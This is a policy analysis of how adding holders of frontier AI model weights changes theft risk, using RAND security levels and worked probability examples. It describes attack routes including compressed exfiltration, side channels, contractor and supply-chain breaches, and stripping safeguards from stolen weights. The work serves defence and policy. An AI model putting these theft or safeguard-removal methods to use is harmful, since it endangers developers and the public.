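# The Theft Risk Added by Each Further Holder of Frontier AI Model Weights

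## Model weights, their custodians and the dispute over adding one

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training, and they make up nearly all of a trained model. Anyone with the weights, enough suitable chips and the short program that describes how the numbers fit together can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private. These are called closed weights, unlike open weights, which anyone can download. Copies of closed models now sit in more places than before, including some run by governments, and people disagree about how much each further copy adds to the chance that someone steals the weights.

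*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, put the weights of frontier models (the most capable of their time) in the terabytes. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and would take about four and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. RAND expected the size to help defenders a little, because a transfer that big is easier to notice or block. It also helps that weights are one identifiable thing. Know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out, and some of it can be passed on in a brief conversation. Because weights stay in files, it makes sense to count copies of them.

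### Why theft is worse than misuse

When a criminal misuses a model through a paid service, the company that runs it can monitor requests, refuse some of them, close the account, and change the model for all users at once. The company has none of these controls over a thief who runs a stolen copy of the weights. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power and the model's architecture. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, and the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

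Many of a model's safeguards are built into its weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary who obtains the weights could remove these safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale. The methods are well known from open models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe people retraining such models on harmful examples or removing the code that blocks harmful use. They expect a stolen closed model to pose similar risks, though closed models are on average more capable.

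Once model weights are stolen or leaked, the owner cannot get them back, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep it and share it again even after a website takes the file down. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked and could not be recovered: Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases, the developer had already given copies to people outside the company.

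### Holding, hosting and using a model

A custodian is an organisation that holds a usable copy of the weights at one or more sites. In the simplest case, the organisation stores the files on its machines, its staff manage the encryption keys, and someone with the right access could copy the weights in readable form. The developer is always a custodian in this sense.

A cloud company may instead host weights that it cannot read. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a task force of engineers from AI companies, government and data-centre firms, describes how this should work. The weights reach the machine encrypted. The AI chip decrypts them internally and encrypts whatever it passes back to the rest of the computer. The cloud company owns the building and the servers, but its administrators see only encrypted data.

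It is less clear how far to trust this arrangement today. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for part of the isolation, and commercial vendors leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against. A host whose technicians can open the cabinet has the access such attacks require. An encrypted host is therefore less than a full custodian, but how much less depends on the chip and on who keeps the keys.

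A customer who uses a model remotely does not hold its weights and so is not a custodian. Bengio and colleagues rank access by degree, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and APIs (connections through which a customer's software sends requests), to weights that anyone may download. The weights stay with their existing holders at every level before download. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the defences of AI companies, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access that a contractor had received. A company can cut off this kind of access once it finds out, but it cannot cut off the use of a stolen file.

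### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most public discussion of weight security uses a scale from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defined a security level for defending against each (SL1 to SL5). Each class has the capabilities of the classes below it.

| Attacker class | Who belongs to it | Matching security level |
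|---|---|---|
| OC1 | These are amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and more experienced ones who attack at random. | An SL1 system can likely stop amateur attempts. |
| OC2 | These are professional hackers working alone, and capable groups that give the target little effort. | An SL2 system can likely stop most opportunistic professional attempts. |
| OC3 | This class takes in major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. | An SL3 system can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. |
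| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies belong here when they run standard operations, of which the top states can manage more than 100 a year. | An SL4 system can likely stop most of these standard operations. |
| OC5 | This class covers the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. | An SL5 system could plausibly stop most of these operations. |

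RAND deliberately used weaker wording in the last row. Thiergart and colleagues describe an OC5 operation as comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would likely require help from the national security community. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would hold against everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

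Only SL3 and above cover insiders, meaning people with authorised access who could steal the weights or help someone else do so. An SL2 rating therefore gives no assurance against the owner's employees.

Public estimates of the developers' security levels come from outsiders and from what the companies write about themselves. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the task force's co-lead, guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well behind. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the companies broadly at SL3, with a few measures closer to SL4, such as Anthropic's practice of letting machines run only approved programs.

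Anthropic's own statements are consistent with this. In May 2025 it described new protections against non-state attackers, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. In its current roadmap, updated in October 2026, Anthropic refers to weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft but declines to promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies and cautioned that written commitments may not reflect actual practice. SL3 is still the best public estimate of the leading companies' security, and SL3 defences are not designed to stop a determined intelligence service.

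### Who already holds a copy

The first holder of a model's weights is its developer, which may keep copies at several sites. Anthropic added security goals in October 2026 because it was expanding its own data-centre construction and its "bare-metal" deployments, where it runs directly on the machines without a cloud company's software in between. Some copies have been kept in much less protected places. In May 2025, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though she expected companies to confine them to data centres.

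Commercial cloud companies can also be custodians. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI names Microsoft as its technology partner and says third parties get access through an API, which keeps the weights controlled. Anthropic has used more distributors, offering Mythos Preview, a model it restricted to selected organisations, through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Including Anthropic, that makes as many as four custodians. The number could be lower, since a developer can run a model on its own machines and use a cloud company only to sell access.

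Classified clouds are the newest addition. On 30 July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the biggest AI companies, announced that it would run its platform for American intelligence agencies and the Pentagon inside Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), the sealed rooms where the United States stores and analyses classified intelligence. Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the contractor Leidos will handle what a commercial cloud company cannot: accreditation, secure architecture, cyber operations and the fit with each agency's mission. The deal adds a copy of a closed model only when a developer's weights are placed there. Some developers' models were already in classified settings. Anthropic, for example, said in June 2025 that national security agencies were using its Claude Gov models in such settings.

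At least one national laboratory belongs on the list as well, since OpenAI put a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos in 2025.

These should not be added into one total, because they involve different developers and different models. Most of the details needed to count the custodians of any single model are not public. Outsiders do not know how many copies each custodian keeps, at which sites, whether the cloud companies hold readable or encrypted weights, who has the keys, or how many people could reach the files. Some of this secrecy is deliberate, as when Anthropic removes parts of its roadmap before publication to avoid telling attackers too much about its defences. Judging from the public arrangements alone, a fair guess seems to be between two and half a dozen custodians for a leading model sold through cloud companies.

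The weights of a frontier model rarely have only one custodian, so a government laboratory that asks for them would usually be adding to the existing holders. The useful measure is therefore marginal risk, the change in the overall chance of theft from adding one custodian to those that already exist. It also matters whether the laboratory receives an additional copy or a replacement for one that the developer deletes or never makes.

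### The case against another custodian

Opponents of adding a copy base most of their argument on two facts: a thief needs only one copy, and nobody can undo the theft. If the weights are stored in five places, an attacker can try all five and needs to succeed at only one. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among its 38 attack routes, and warns that such a copy leaves the weights open to theft even where security is otherwise comprehensive.

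A new holder also brings a building, a network, suppliers, administrators and a way of moving the files in. All of these widen the attack surface, the set of points at which an outsider could try to reach the weights. Thiergart argues that, in general, complexity opens more attack surface, and concludes that the strongest protection requires radically simpler systems. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues confines each isolated enclave that holds the weights to a single facility. RAND likewise advises developers to centralise their copies on a limited number of monitored systems, and some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the low tens. A second organisation adds its own staff, whom the developer does not choose.

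Even a well-intentioned recipient can add to the risk of theft. Meta and Mistral had reasons to trust the outsiders who received their models, and the models leaked anyway.

Approving another custodian also sets a precedent. Bengio and colleagues observe that successive releases of open models can each add a seemingly acceptable amount of risk and together add a substantial amount. The same reasoning applies to custodians. An official who approves one laboratory because the added risk is small will find it hard to refuse the next, and every request will look modest beside the copies that already exist.

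The argument applies even if the new site is well run. Security at a new laboratory does not protect the copies already in commercial data centres, so even a perfect facility would at best leave the overall chance of theft unchanged, and no facility is perfect. On this view, an additional copy can only raise the risk, and those who want one should have to show that they cannot do the work by remote access.

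### The case for a hardened government facility

Defenders of government custody reply that custodians differ too much for a simple count to mean much. Their argument concerns hardened facilities, which have guarded buildings, vetted staff and isolated networks, and are built to resist foreign intelligence services. A company that sells a model has to keep it available online, which RAND treats as a serious limit on how far the company can isolate it. A laboratory whose own staff use the model inside the building doesn't need to keep it online, so it can run the model behind an air gap, with no connection to outside networks.

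Governments already practice much of what the best protection requires. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes a completely isolated network and protection equivalent to what the United States requires for its most sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues take their building requirements from the American government's rules for SCIFs. They describe their staff-vetting scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances but leave open whether it is strong enough. Bengio and colleagues point out that private companies also lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a forum post, concludes that government involvement is likely necessary but carries risks of its own.

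The companies are not yet close to SL5, which the SL5 task force hopes to make achievable by 2028 or 2029. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to run some models in isolation soon, but it had prioritized other work over the corresponding physical security.

A foreign service that wants the weights will look for the copy that is easiest to steal. If the commercial copies are protected at about SL3, a service able to break into a hardened laboratory could more easily steal from a commercial site, so the laboratory's copy would add very little to its chances of getting the weights.

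A stronger version of the argument is that government custody can lower the risk of theft. Agencies that want to use a frontier model will use it somewhere. If a hardened site takes over work that would otherwise need another copy on commercial servers, the number of copies stays the same and one of them is better guarded. Refusing the laboratory a copy would then leave sensitive work, and the weights it requires, on less protected machines.

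## How the chance of theft changes when a custodian is added

Both sides of this dispute rely on arithmetic they rarely write down. The formula for a thief who can try every site differs from the formula for one who robs only the weakest. Depending on which applies, adding the same laboratory can appear to raise the chance of theft, leave it unchanged or even lower it.

### Custodians whose risks are separate

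Suppose n custodians hold the same weights, with chances p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of having them stolen in a given year. Suppose also that the thefts are independent, meaning that a theft from one custodian does not change the chance of a theft from another.

The weights stay secret only if every custodian keeps them secret. Custodian 1 manages this with probability 1 − p₁, custodian 2 with probability 1 − p₂, and independence allows us to multiply. The chance that at least one site loses the weights is therefore:

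1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A new custodian with its own chance q adds one more factor, 1 − q, to the product. The overall chance then rises by:

q × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If thefts are independent, the marginal risk of adding a custodian is that custodian's own chance of theft multiplied by the chance that nobody steals the weights from any other custodian. The second factor matters because a theft from the new custodian makes no difference to this measure if someone has already stolen the weights elsewhere.

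Some illustrative numbers help here, though nobody has measured the real ones. Take five custodians with a 3% chance each. All five keep the weights secret with probability 0.97⁵, or 85.9%, so the overall chance of theft is 14.1% a year. A sixth custodian at 3% adds 3% × 85.9%, which is 2.6 percentage points. A hardened laboratory with a chance of 0.5% adds only 0.4 points. (The 0.5% stands in for what supporters of such laboratories believe and is not a finding about any real one.)

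Opponents are right that an additional copy raises the risk however good the site is. But the number of custodians is a poor measure of that risk, as supporters argue, because one ordinary site adds about as much as six hardened laboratories. If, as some worry, approving one hardened laboratory sets a precedent for approving five more, each adding a negligible 0.4 points, the six together add about 2.5 points.

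The formula also assumes that a new custodian doesn't change the risk at the existing sites, which may not be true. Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic, describes in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* how Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into some of the less secure companies in the project and using that access to reach others. If a link to a new laboratory raised the chance of theft at each of the five existing sites from 3% to 3.2%, that alone would raise the overall chance by 0.9 percentage points, about twice what the laboratory adds through its own weaknesses.

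A government that shares its threat intelligence when it becomes a custodian might also make the existing sites safer. In this example, reducing the chance of theft at one of them from 3% to 2.5% would be enough to cancel the risk the laboratory itself adds. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging AI developers into a single project, distinguishes attack surface that grows with the number of organisations, because each has its own security systems, from attack surface that grows with the total number of people and buildings. A laboratory whose staff would otherwise have used the model at another custodian's site adds new security systems but fewer new people than it seems to.

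### A flaw that several custodians share

Custodians of the same model are likely to run it on similar chips with similar software. One bug in that software could expose all of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The formula that assumes independent risks does not account for this.

If each site's total chance of theft stays at 3%, but 2 percentage points of that come from a shared flaw that would expose the weights at every site and the rest from weaknesses particular to each site, the overall chance for five custodians falls from 14.1% to 6.9%. It falls because many of the thefts that the independent formula counted separately are now the same event. A sixth custodian of the same kind adds just under one point instead of 2.6, because a thief who exploits the shared flaw can already get the weights from the other five. If all of the 3% came from the shared flaw, the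 overall chance would be 3% for any number of custodians, and another custodian would add nothing.

This supports the case for adding a copy. It also means that varied equipment raises the risk when a thief can take the secret from any site, because a site built from different parts brings new flaws, while a close copy of an existing site mostly repeats the old ones. The opposite is true for keeping a service running, where engineers prefer varied equipment so that one fault cannot stop everything. A laboratory behind an air gap is an intermediate case. It may run the same faulty software, but an attacker who knows about the fault still has to reach the machines.

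A flaw shared by all custodians reduces the risk a newcomer adds, but only because it makes the whole group more vulnerable, so it is a limited argument for adding a custodian. The newcomer can also make the flaw more dangerous. If five custodians install a fix within a day and the sixth takes a month, the sixth remains exposed for weeks after the others are protected. Air-gapped sites are prone to such delays because someone has to carry the update in.

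### Attackers who choose their target

The calculation so far treats thefts like accidents, but attackers on the scale of an intelligence service choose where to strike. It therefore helps to separate the chance of an attack from the chance that it succeeds. Suppose there is a 10% chance in any year that a serious attacker goes after these weights, and that an attack succeeds 30% of the time at an ordinary site and 5% of the time at a hardened laboratory. Multiplying gives the same 3% and 0.5% as before.

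If the attacker makes only one attempt, at the site where it is most likely to succeed, the overall chance of theft is 10% × 30%, or 3%, whether there is one ordinary custodian or five. Adding the hardened laboratory doesn't raise that chance either, because the attacker has no reason to choose it over an ordinary site. The claim that a well-guarded government copy is harmless rests on this calculation.

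By the same arithmetic, adding a careless custodian raises the overall chance of theft. If an attempt at the new site would succeed half the time, the attacker goes there, and the overall chance rises from 3% to 5%. These figures assume the attacker knows which site is weakest. An attacker who picked one of the six at random would sometimes waste the attempt on the laboratory, so adding the laboratory would lower the overall chance to about 2.6%. But a service that spends a year or more preparing an operation is unlikely to choose blindly.

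If the attacker instead tries every site, with the same 30% odds at each of five ordinary custodians, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Allowing for the 10% chance that the attacker appears at all, the risk is 8.3% a year. Opponents are right that several sites are far more exposed to this attacker than one would be. But a sixth ordinary site adds only half a percentage point, and the hardened laboratory less than a tenth of a point, because the attacker has usually succeeded at one of the first five. An extra site matters more when the existing ones are well secured. If all five were hardened, with 5% odds each, a sixth of the same quality would add 0.4 points to a total of only 2.3%.

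Which attacker is more realistic probably depends on the scale of the operation. RAND points out that a state with existing tools and infrastructure can use the same capability many times, and that one more attack costs it far less than developing the capability. It also cites documents showing that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. A state working at that pace could try every custodian of a leading model. But Ladish notes that the most valuable tools, which exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker, cost millions of dollars to replace once a defender notices them. States therefore have to be selective about where they use these tools.

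Standard state operations (RAND's OC4) plausibly resemble the attacker who tries every site, while the handful of top-priority operations (OC5) are plausibly closer to the one who picks the weakest. Both have a good chance of defeating SL3 defences, so a laboratory that is much more secure than the commercial sites adds little risk of theft in either case.

### What economists say about weakest links

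Economists have studied this problem for decades, in work on dikes and alliances as well as computers. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares ways that separate efforts can combine into a good that everyone shares. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much of the good the group gets, while under the best-shot rule, the largest does. Secrecy follows the weakest-link rule when an attacker always picks the easiest site.

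Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the idea to computer systems whose reliability depends on several parties, each weighing the cost of effort against the benefit of a working system. In the weakest-link case, no party gains by making more effort than the least careful one, so the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of effort for everyone.

Varian finds that when reliability depends on the weakest party, adding identical parties does not change it. If the parties' costs differ, reliability falls as the group grows, because each newcomer may be worse than the worst so far. The decline can be slow. If each custodian's yearly chance of theft is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 6%, the worst of five will average 5%, and the worst of six about 5.1%. An official who approves new sites can prevent this decline by refusing any site weaker than the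 weakest existing one, so under this rule a minimum standard matters more than a limit on numbers.

Neither side of the dispute says much about how a new custodian affects the effort others put into security, though this could be important. In Varian's model, a careless newcomer gives the careful parties a reason to spend less, since their extra spending no longer protects anything. A developer that had paid for SL4 might question the expense once an SL2 site held the same files. Real developers have other reasons to guard their weights, including reputation and the cost of training, so the effect is probably weaker than in the model. Hirshleifer also argues that underinvestment in a shared good tends to be milder when the good depends on the weakest contributor than when contributions simply add up. He used this to explain why people do their duty in disasters, when everyone's survival may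 depend on each person.

Varian also considered how the law could encourage more care. Setting a standard of due care and holding liable only those who fall short of it works better than making the party that fails pay for all the damage, which is not enough in general. The case for a standard is stronger still for model weights, because no payment can recover a stolen file.

### Custody for thirty days

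The risk of theft also depends on how long a site holds the files. If the risk is constant through the year, a custodian with a yearly theft chance of p has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ over a fraction t of a year. A yearly chance of 3% is therefore 0.25% over 30 days. If the sixth ordinary custodian in the first example holds the files for 30 days instead of a full year, it adds 0.2 percentage points to the total chance of theft instead of 2.6. The hardened laboratory adds about 0.04 points over the same 30 days.

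IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes a June 2026 order under which developers may volunteer to give US agencies access to some frontier models "for a period of up to 30 days" before other trusted partners receive them. This access need not include a copy of the weights. If it did, a 30-day limit would remove more than nine tenths of the added risk in the simple calculation, which supports the case for giving government a copy.

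The simple calculation understates the risk of a short stay. Part of the risk comes from moving the files in, setting up the machines and wiping them afterwards, and a shorter stay does not reduce that part. Attackers can also break in before the files arrive. RAND reports that most intrusions by capable, persistent groups last for years before anyone discovers them, so an intruder could already be inside the laboratory's network, waiting for files that take only hours to copy.

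A laboratory that receives a new model every month holds weights worth stealing all year. Each developer would face 30 days of risk, but a government adding up the risk across developers should count the full year.

Timing also matters, because before release the developer may be the model's only other custodian. Over the 30 days before release, a developer with a 3% yearly chance of theft has a 0.25% chance of losing the weights, and a second, equally secure site doubles that chance. The chance is still small, but the doubling will matter to people concerned mainly with the newest models.

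### Replacing a custodian

The overall chance of theft can fall if the new copy replaces an old one. If leaks at different sites are independent, replacing a site with chance p by a site with chance q changes the overall chance by (q − p) multiplied by the chance that none of the remaining sites leaks. The risk therefore falls if q is smaller than p. For example, if the hardened laboratory replaces one of the five ordinary custodians, the overall chance falls from 14.1% to 11.9%. The same calculation applies if the new copy replaces one that a developer would otherwise have made.

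Replacing an existing copy is the best case for government custody, and the only case above in which a new holder reliably lowers the risk without changing anyone else's behaviour. The old copy must be deleted, because if the old site keeps a backup, the laboratory's copy is an additional one. The benefit also depends on the attacker. One who makes a single attempt at the weakest site is just as likely to succeed after one of five equally weak sites is removed. Against that attacker, replacement helps only when it removes the weakest copy and no other is as weak.

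The illustrative results in the table all assume five existing custodians, each an ordinary site with a 3% yearly chance of theft, and a laboratory with a 0.5% yearly chance. In the row for a shared flaw, the air gap keeps that flaw from exposing the laboratory.

| Assumption | Overall chance before the change | Change from one more ordinary site | Change from a hardened laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
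| Separate risks, held for a year | 14.1% | +2.6 points | +0.4 points |
| Shared flaw behind most thefts | 6.9% | +1.0 point | +0.5 points |
| One attempt at the weakest site | 3.0% | none | none |
| One attacker who tries every site | 8.3% | +0.5 points | +0.1 points |
| Separate risks, newcomer holds for 30 days | 14.1% | +0.2 points | +0.04 points |
| Separate risks, newcomer replaces one of the five | 14.1% | none | −2.2 points |

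Adding an ordinary site could be harmless or could raise the chance of theft seriously, depending on assumptions that nobody has settled. The range is much narrower for a hardened laboratory that holds an additional copy, and the increase never exceeds half a percentage point. That result depends almost entirely on the assumed 0.5% chance of theft from the laboratory, so the disagreement about laboratories is over whether such a low figure is justified.

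### If the weights are likely to leak anyway

Some supporters of wider access say that a strong state could already steal the weights, so one more holder makes no difference. Ladish said in his 2024 talk that he expected such thefts had already happened. If the premise is true, the arithmetic supports the conclusion. If each of five custodians had a 50% chance of losing the weights in a year, the chance that none did would be only 3%. Adding a sixth custodian with a 3% chance of losing them would then raise the overall chance of theft by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

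But the conclusion holds only while the other sites stay that insecure. If the five custodians improve to 3% each, the same newcomer adds 2.6 percentage points, more than 27 times as much. If they improve to 0.5% each, the newcomer adds 2.9 points and more than doubles the total risk. The developers intend to improve, so a standing arrangement that looked harmless when an official approved it could become the main weakness within a few years.

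Supporters can fairly reply that by the time the other sites are secure, the laboratory may hold only an old model that matters less, and that it could delete the files on a fixed date. This is a good reason to approve custody one model at a time, but it does not justify a permanent arrangement to send the laboratory every new model.

The argument is also flawed because every custodian could use the risk at the other sites to conclude that its own security is a waste of money. If five sites each have a 50% chance of theft, securing one perfectly lowers the overall chance only from 97% to 94%, but bringing all five down to 3% each would lower it to 14%.

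The chance of theft also has to be calculated separately for each class of attacker, because five commercial sites might be nearly open to a top-priority state operation and still stop most criminals. Suppose criminals have a 1% chance a year of stealing the weights from each site, or 4.9% overall. Adding a laboratory with a 3% chance of theft by criminals or its own employees would raise that total by 2.9 points, whatever a foreign intelligence service could already do.

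Finally, the argument rests on the assumption that several thefts are no worse than one. But a state that steals the weights may keep them secret, and a later thief may publish them. If every theft adds harm, a better measure is the expected number of sites that lose the weights, which is the sum of each site's chance of theft. A new custodian with a 3% chance of theft adds 0.03 to that sum, however insecure the other sites are. The harm from a second theft depends on what the stolen copy is worth, but it seems unlikely to be zero.

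### What numbers exist

No public estimate appears to give the chance of theft at a particular commercial data centre or government laboratory. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* comes closest, with a table that rates from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each of 38 attack routes. Each point on the scale covers 20 percentage points, so 1 means a chance of up to 20% and 5 means more than 80%. The route through additional, less secure copies is rated 2 for amateurs and lone professionals, 3 for criminal groups and insiders, and 5 for both classes of state operation.

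RAND's score of 5 is for a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 security. It does not mean that a state has an 80% chance of stealing the weights from any new custodian. RAND also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even when further steps remained. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes.

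The experts also disagreed most about physical break-ins, supply chains, human spies and what states can do, and a comparison with a hardened laboratory would need agreement on these points. They agreed more about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. RAND gives several reasons to think that the scores are too low, including that many state operations never become public.

The scores also don't cover repeated attempts. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success grows with the number of operations. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 40% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries, so even a good defence against one operation can give poor protection over a year.

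Security levels are also hard to turn into yearly chances, because RAND defined them in words such as "likely". In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, Dean (2025) instead defines a site as meeting a level if it has a 95% chance of resisting the matching class of attacker in an attempt lasting less than two months. Six such attempts in a row over a year would have a 26% chance of at least one success. In Dean's scenario, China steals a leading American model in early 2027. He also reports that security professionals polled at workshops largely agreed on whether a state would steal such a model before 2030, and he takes their answers as a sign that current defences fall far short. These forecasts treat each company as a whole and do not distinguish between custodians.

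The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed an informal standard for "state-proof" security, which he considers roughly equal to SL5. A site meets it if a Chinese operation that ranked among the country's top three cyberattacks of the year would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. Even at such a site, the attack would have a 10 to 20% chance of succeeding within two years, or about 5 to 11% per year. These figures assume that an attack takes place, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.5% in the examples. For the site's yearly chance of theft to be 0.5%, the chance of a top-priority attack on it in a given year would have to be no more than about one in ten, which may be optimistic for the weights of a leading model.

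Bengio and colleagues reported no publicly known thefts of leading closed models' weights up to December 2025, which provides a weak check on the 3% figure for ordinary sites. Suppose that by then custodians had held these models for a combined 50 years, counting each custodian's time separately. With a 3% yearly chance of theft at each site, there would still be about a 22% chance of no thefts, while at 6% that chance would be less than 5%. The record is therefore consistent with 3% or any lower figure. But it includes only thefts that somebody detected and disclosed, and a careful intelligence service would try to avoid both. It also provides no evidence about hardened laboratories, which have held these models too briefly to have a record of their own.

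## What a new copy exposes to outside attackers

The arithmetic treats a site's yearly chance of theft as one number, but attackers can reach the files in many ways. RAND lists 38 of them in nine categories, from guessed passwords to military takeovers, and says that attackers have already used the vast majority. Another custodian gives attackers a new target for some of these methods, but others go through chips and software that existing custodians already use. This section follows a copy from its arrival at a site to its deletion to show how much of the exposure is new.

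### From arrival to deletion

A developer with several data centres already sends weights between them, so sending a copy to a new custodian adds little exposure on the developer's side. The new targets are the link, the receiving machine and the recipient's keys. Encrypting the weights in transit removes most of the danger on the link, because an attacker who records the traffic can't use it without the key. Even RAND's lowest security level calls for this encryption.

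At SL3, RAND also calls for several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, to approve each full copy, and for no more than 20 people to be able to make one. A developer can enforce these rules on its own staff, but it doesn't control the recipient's staff once they can copy the files too.

If the new site has no network connection, someone has to carry the files in and could lose them on the way. RAND mentions a Heathrow Airport employee who in 2017 dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held the airport's patrol details and its plans for protecting the Queen.

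Almost everything involved in storing the weights at a new site is new, including the building, guards, servers and administrators' accounts. For SL3, RAND recommends at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines, frequent sweeps for intruders (such as hourly) and regular searches for unauthorised devices. A new site may do all of this as well as the existing ones, but it has to do it separately. Encrypting the stored files gives only limited protection, because an intruder who reaches the machines can leave behind a device that waits until an authorised person unlocks the files.

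To run the model, the site decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of its AI chips. Existing custodians already have many of the weaknesses at this stage. In January 2024, for example, researchers revealed a flaw in graphics chips that let one program read another program's data in the chip's memory, possibly including model weights. Such a flaw is present wherever the affected chips are used, but an attacker still has to get a program onto the same machine, and a new site gives them more machines to try.

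A new building also gives attackers another place to pick up signals from computers. Computers give off heat, sound and radio signals, and their power use varies. An attacker nearby can sometimes work out secrets from these. Many experts think a full set of weights is too large to steal this way, but an encryption key is small enough. *AI Security Priorities* proposes hardware that would enforce protections on weights, which could make every site safer, but it still counts securing weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

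How the site uses the model matters as much as where it keeps the files. A copy that only takes in text and returns text is fairly easy to guard. For researchers who need more, RAND suggests letting them run their own code on a server whose total output is limited, for instance to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, or having them work in an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave. According to RAND, much popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works inside) fails its requirements because it gives the user the full weights. A laboratory that asks for the weights when it could use remote access may well want them for this kind of work, which could make its copy harder to guard than one used only to answer customers' questions.

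An attacker can send a model a great many questions and use the answers to work out part of its weights or train an imitation, without stealing the files. If the developer sells public access to the model, this exposure already exists, and a laboratory where only the staff use the model adds almost nothing to it.

A thief who has broken into a server with an outside connection can send the weights out in small pieces, hidden in ordinary traffic. The size of the weights used to make this slow, but Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that compressing them 16 to 100 times would cut the theft from months to days. The thief can then use some extra training to repair the damage that compression does to the model. In their model of detection, if defenders have a 1% chance of noticing the theft each day, a 160-day theft succeeds about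 20% of the time and a ten-day theft about 90% of the time. They ran their main tests on small open models, so the figures for frontier models are extrapolations, although they found signs that larger models compress better. Compression also weakens the protection from RAND's output limit. If output is limited to 1% of the weights' full size per year, a thief would need a century to remove uncompressed weights, but only a year if they were 100 times smaller.

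A new site usually brings in contractors to maintain its machines and building, and attackers can get in through them. In the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, attackers first broke into a heating and air conditioning contractor, then used its access to Target's network. Other suppliers serve many sites at once. A 2022 breach at Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, gave attackers a way into 366 companies, and the attackers had reached Okta through one of its own vendors. A second holder of the weights adds less of this risk if it uses the same login provider as the first than if it brings in a new one.

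An official who approves one more custodian also approves any further copies that custodian makes. RAND's entry for additional, less secure copies includes those that people make on purpose, such as backups and researchers' local files, and those that people forget, such as leftovers from training or a temporary file that someone meant to delete. The security team may not know that these forgotten copies exist. Attackers once obtained user data from Uber by targeting database backups in an environment that was less secure than the main one.

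Deletion ends the exposure only if it covers every file containing the weights. RAND knows of multiple companies that threw away hard drives without properly destroying the data. A site that has only stored encrypted weights can make any forgotten file useless by destroying the keys, but the developer still has to trust the site's claim that no readable copy remains. If a laboratory promises to hold a model for only 30 days, that claim may be the hardest part of the promise to check.

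### Routes that multiply and routes that sites share

The table goes through RAND's nine categories and gives a rough judgement, which is not RAND's, of what another site adds in each.

| RAND's category | Routes | What the attacker does | What another site adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses software flaws to run commands on the target's machines | Little, if the sites run the same software |
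| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricks people out of their logins, or guesses or steals them | New people and accounts |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaks the systems that check identities or encrypt data | Little, if the sites use the same products |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finds a badly configured system, a neglected copy or a weaker login | New mistakes to find |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits machine-learning software, or learns about the model from its answers | Little, if the sites run the same software |
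| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Crosses an air gap, taps a line or picks up signals from the machines | New rooms and cables |
| Physical access | 7 | Enters the site, plants or steals devices, or uses force | A new building |
| Supply chain | 3 | Goes through suppliers of equipment, code or services | New local suppliers, but often the same makers of chips and code |
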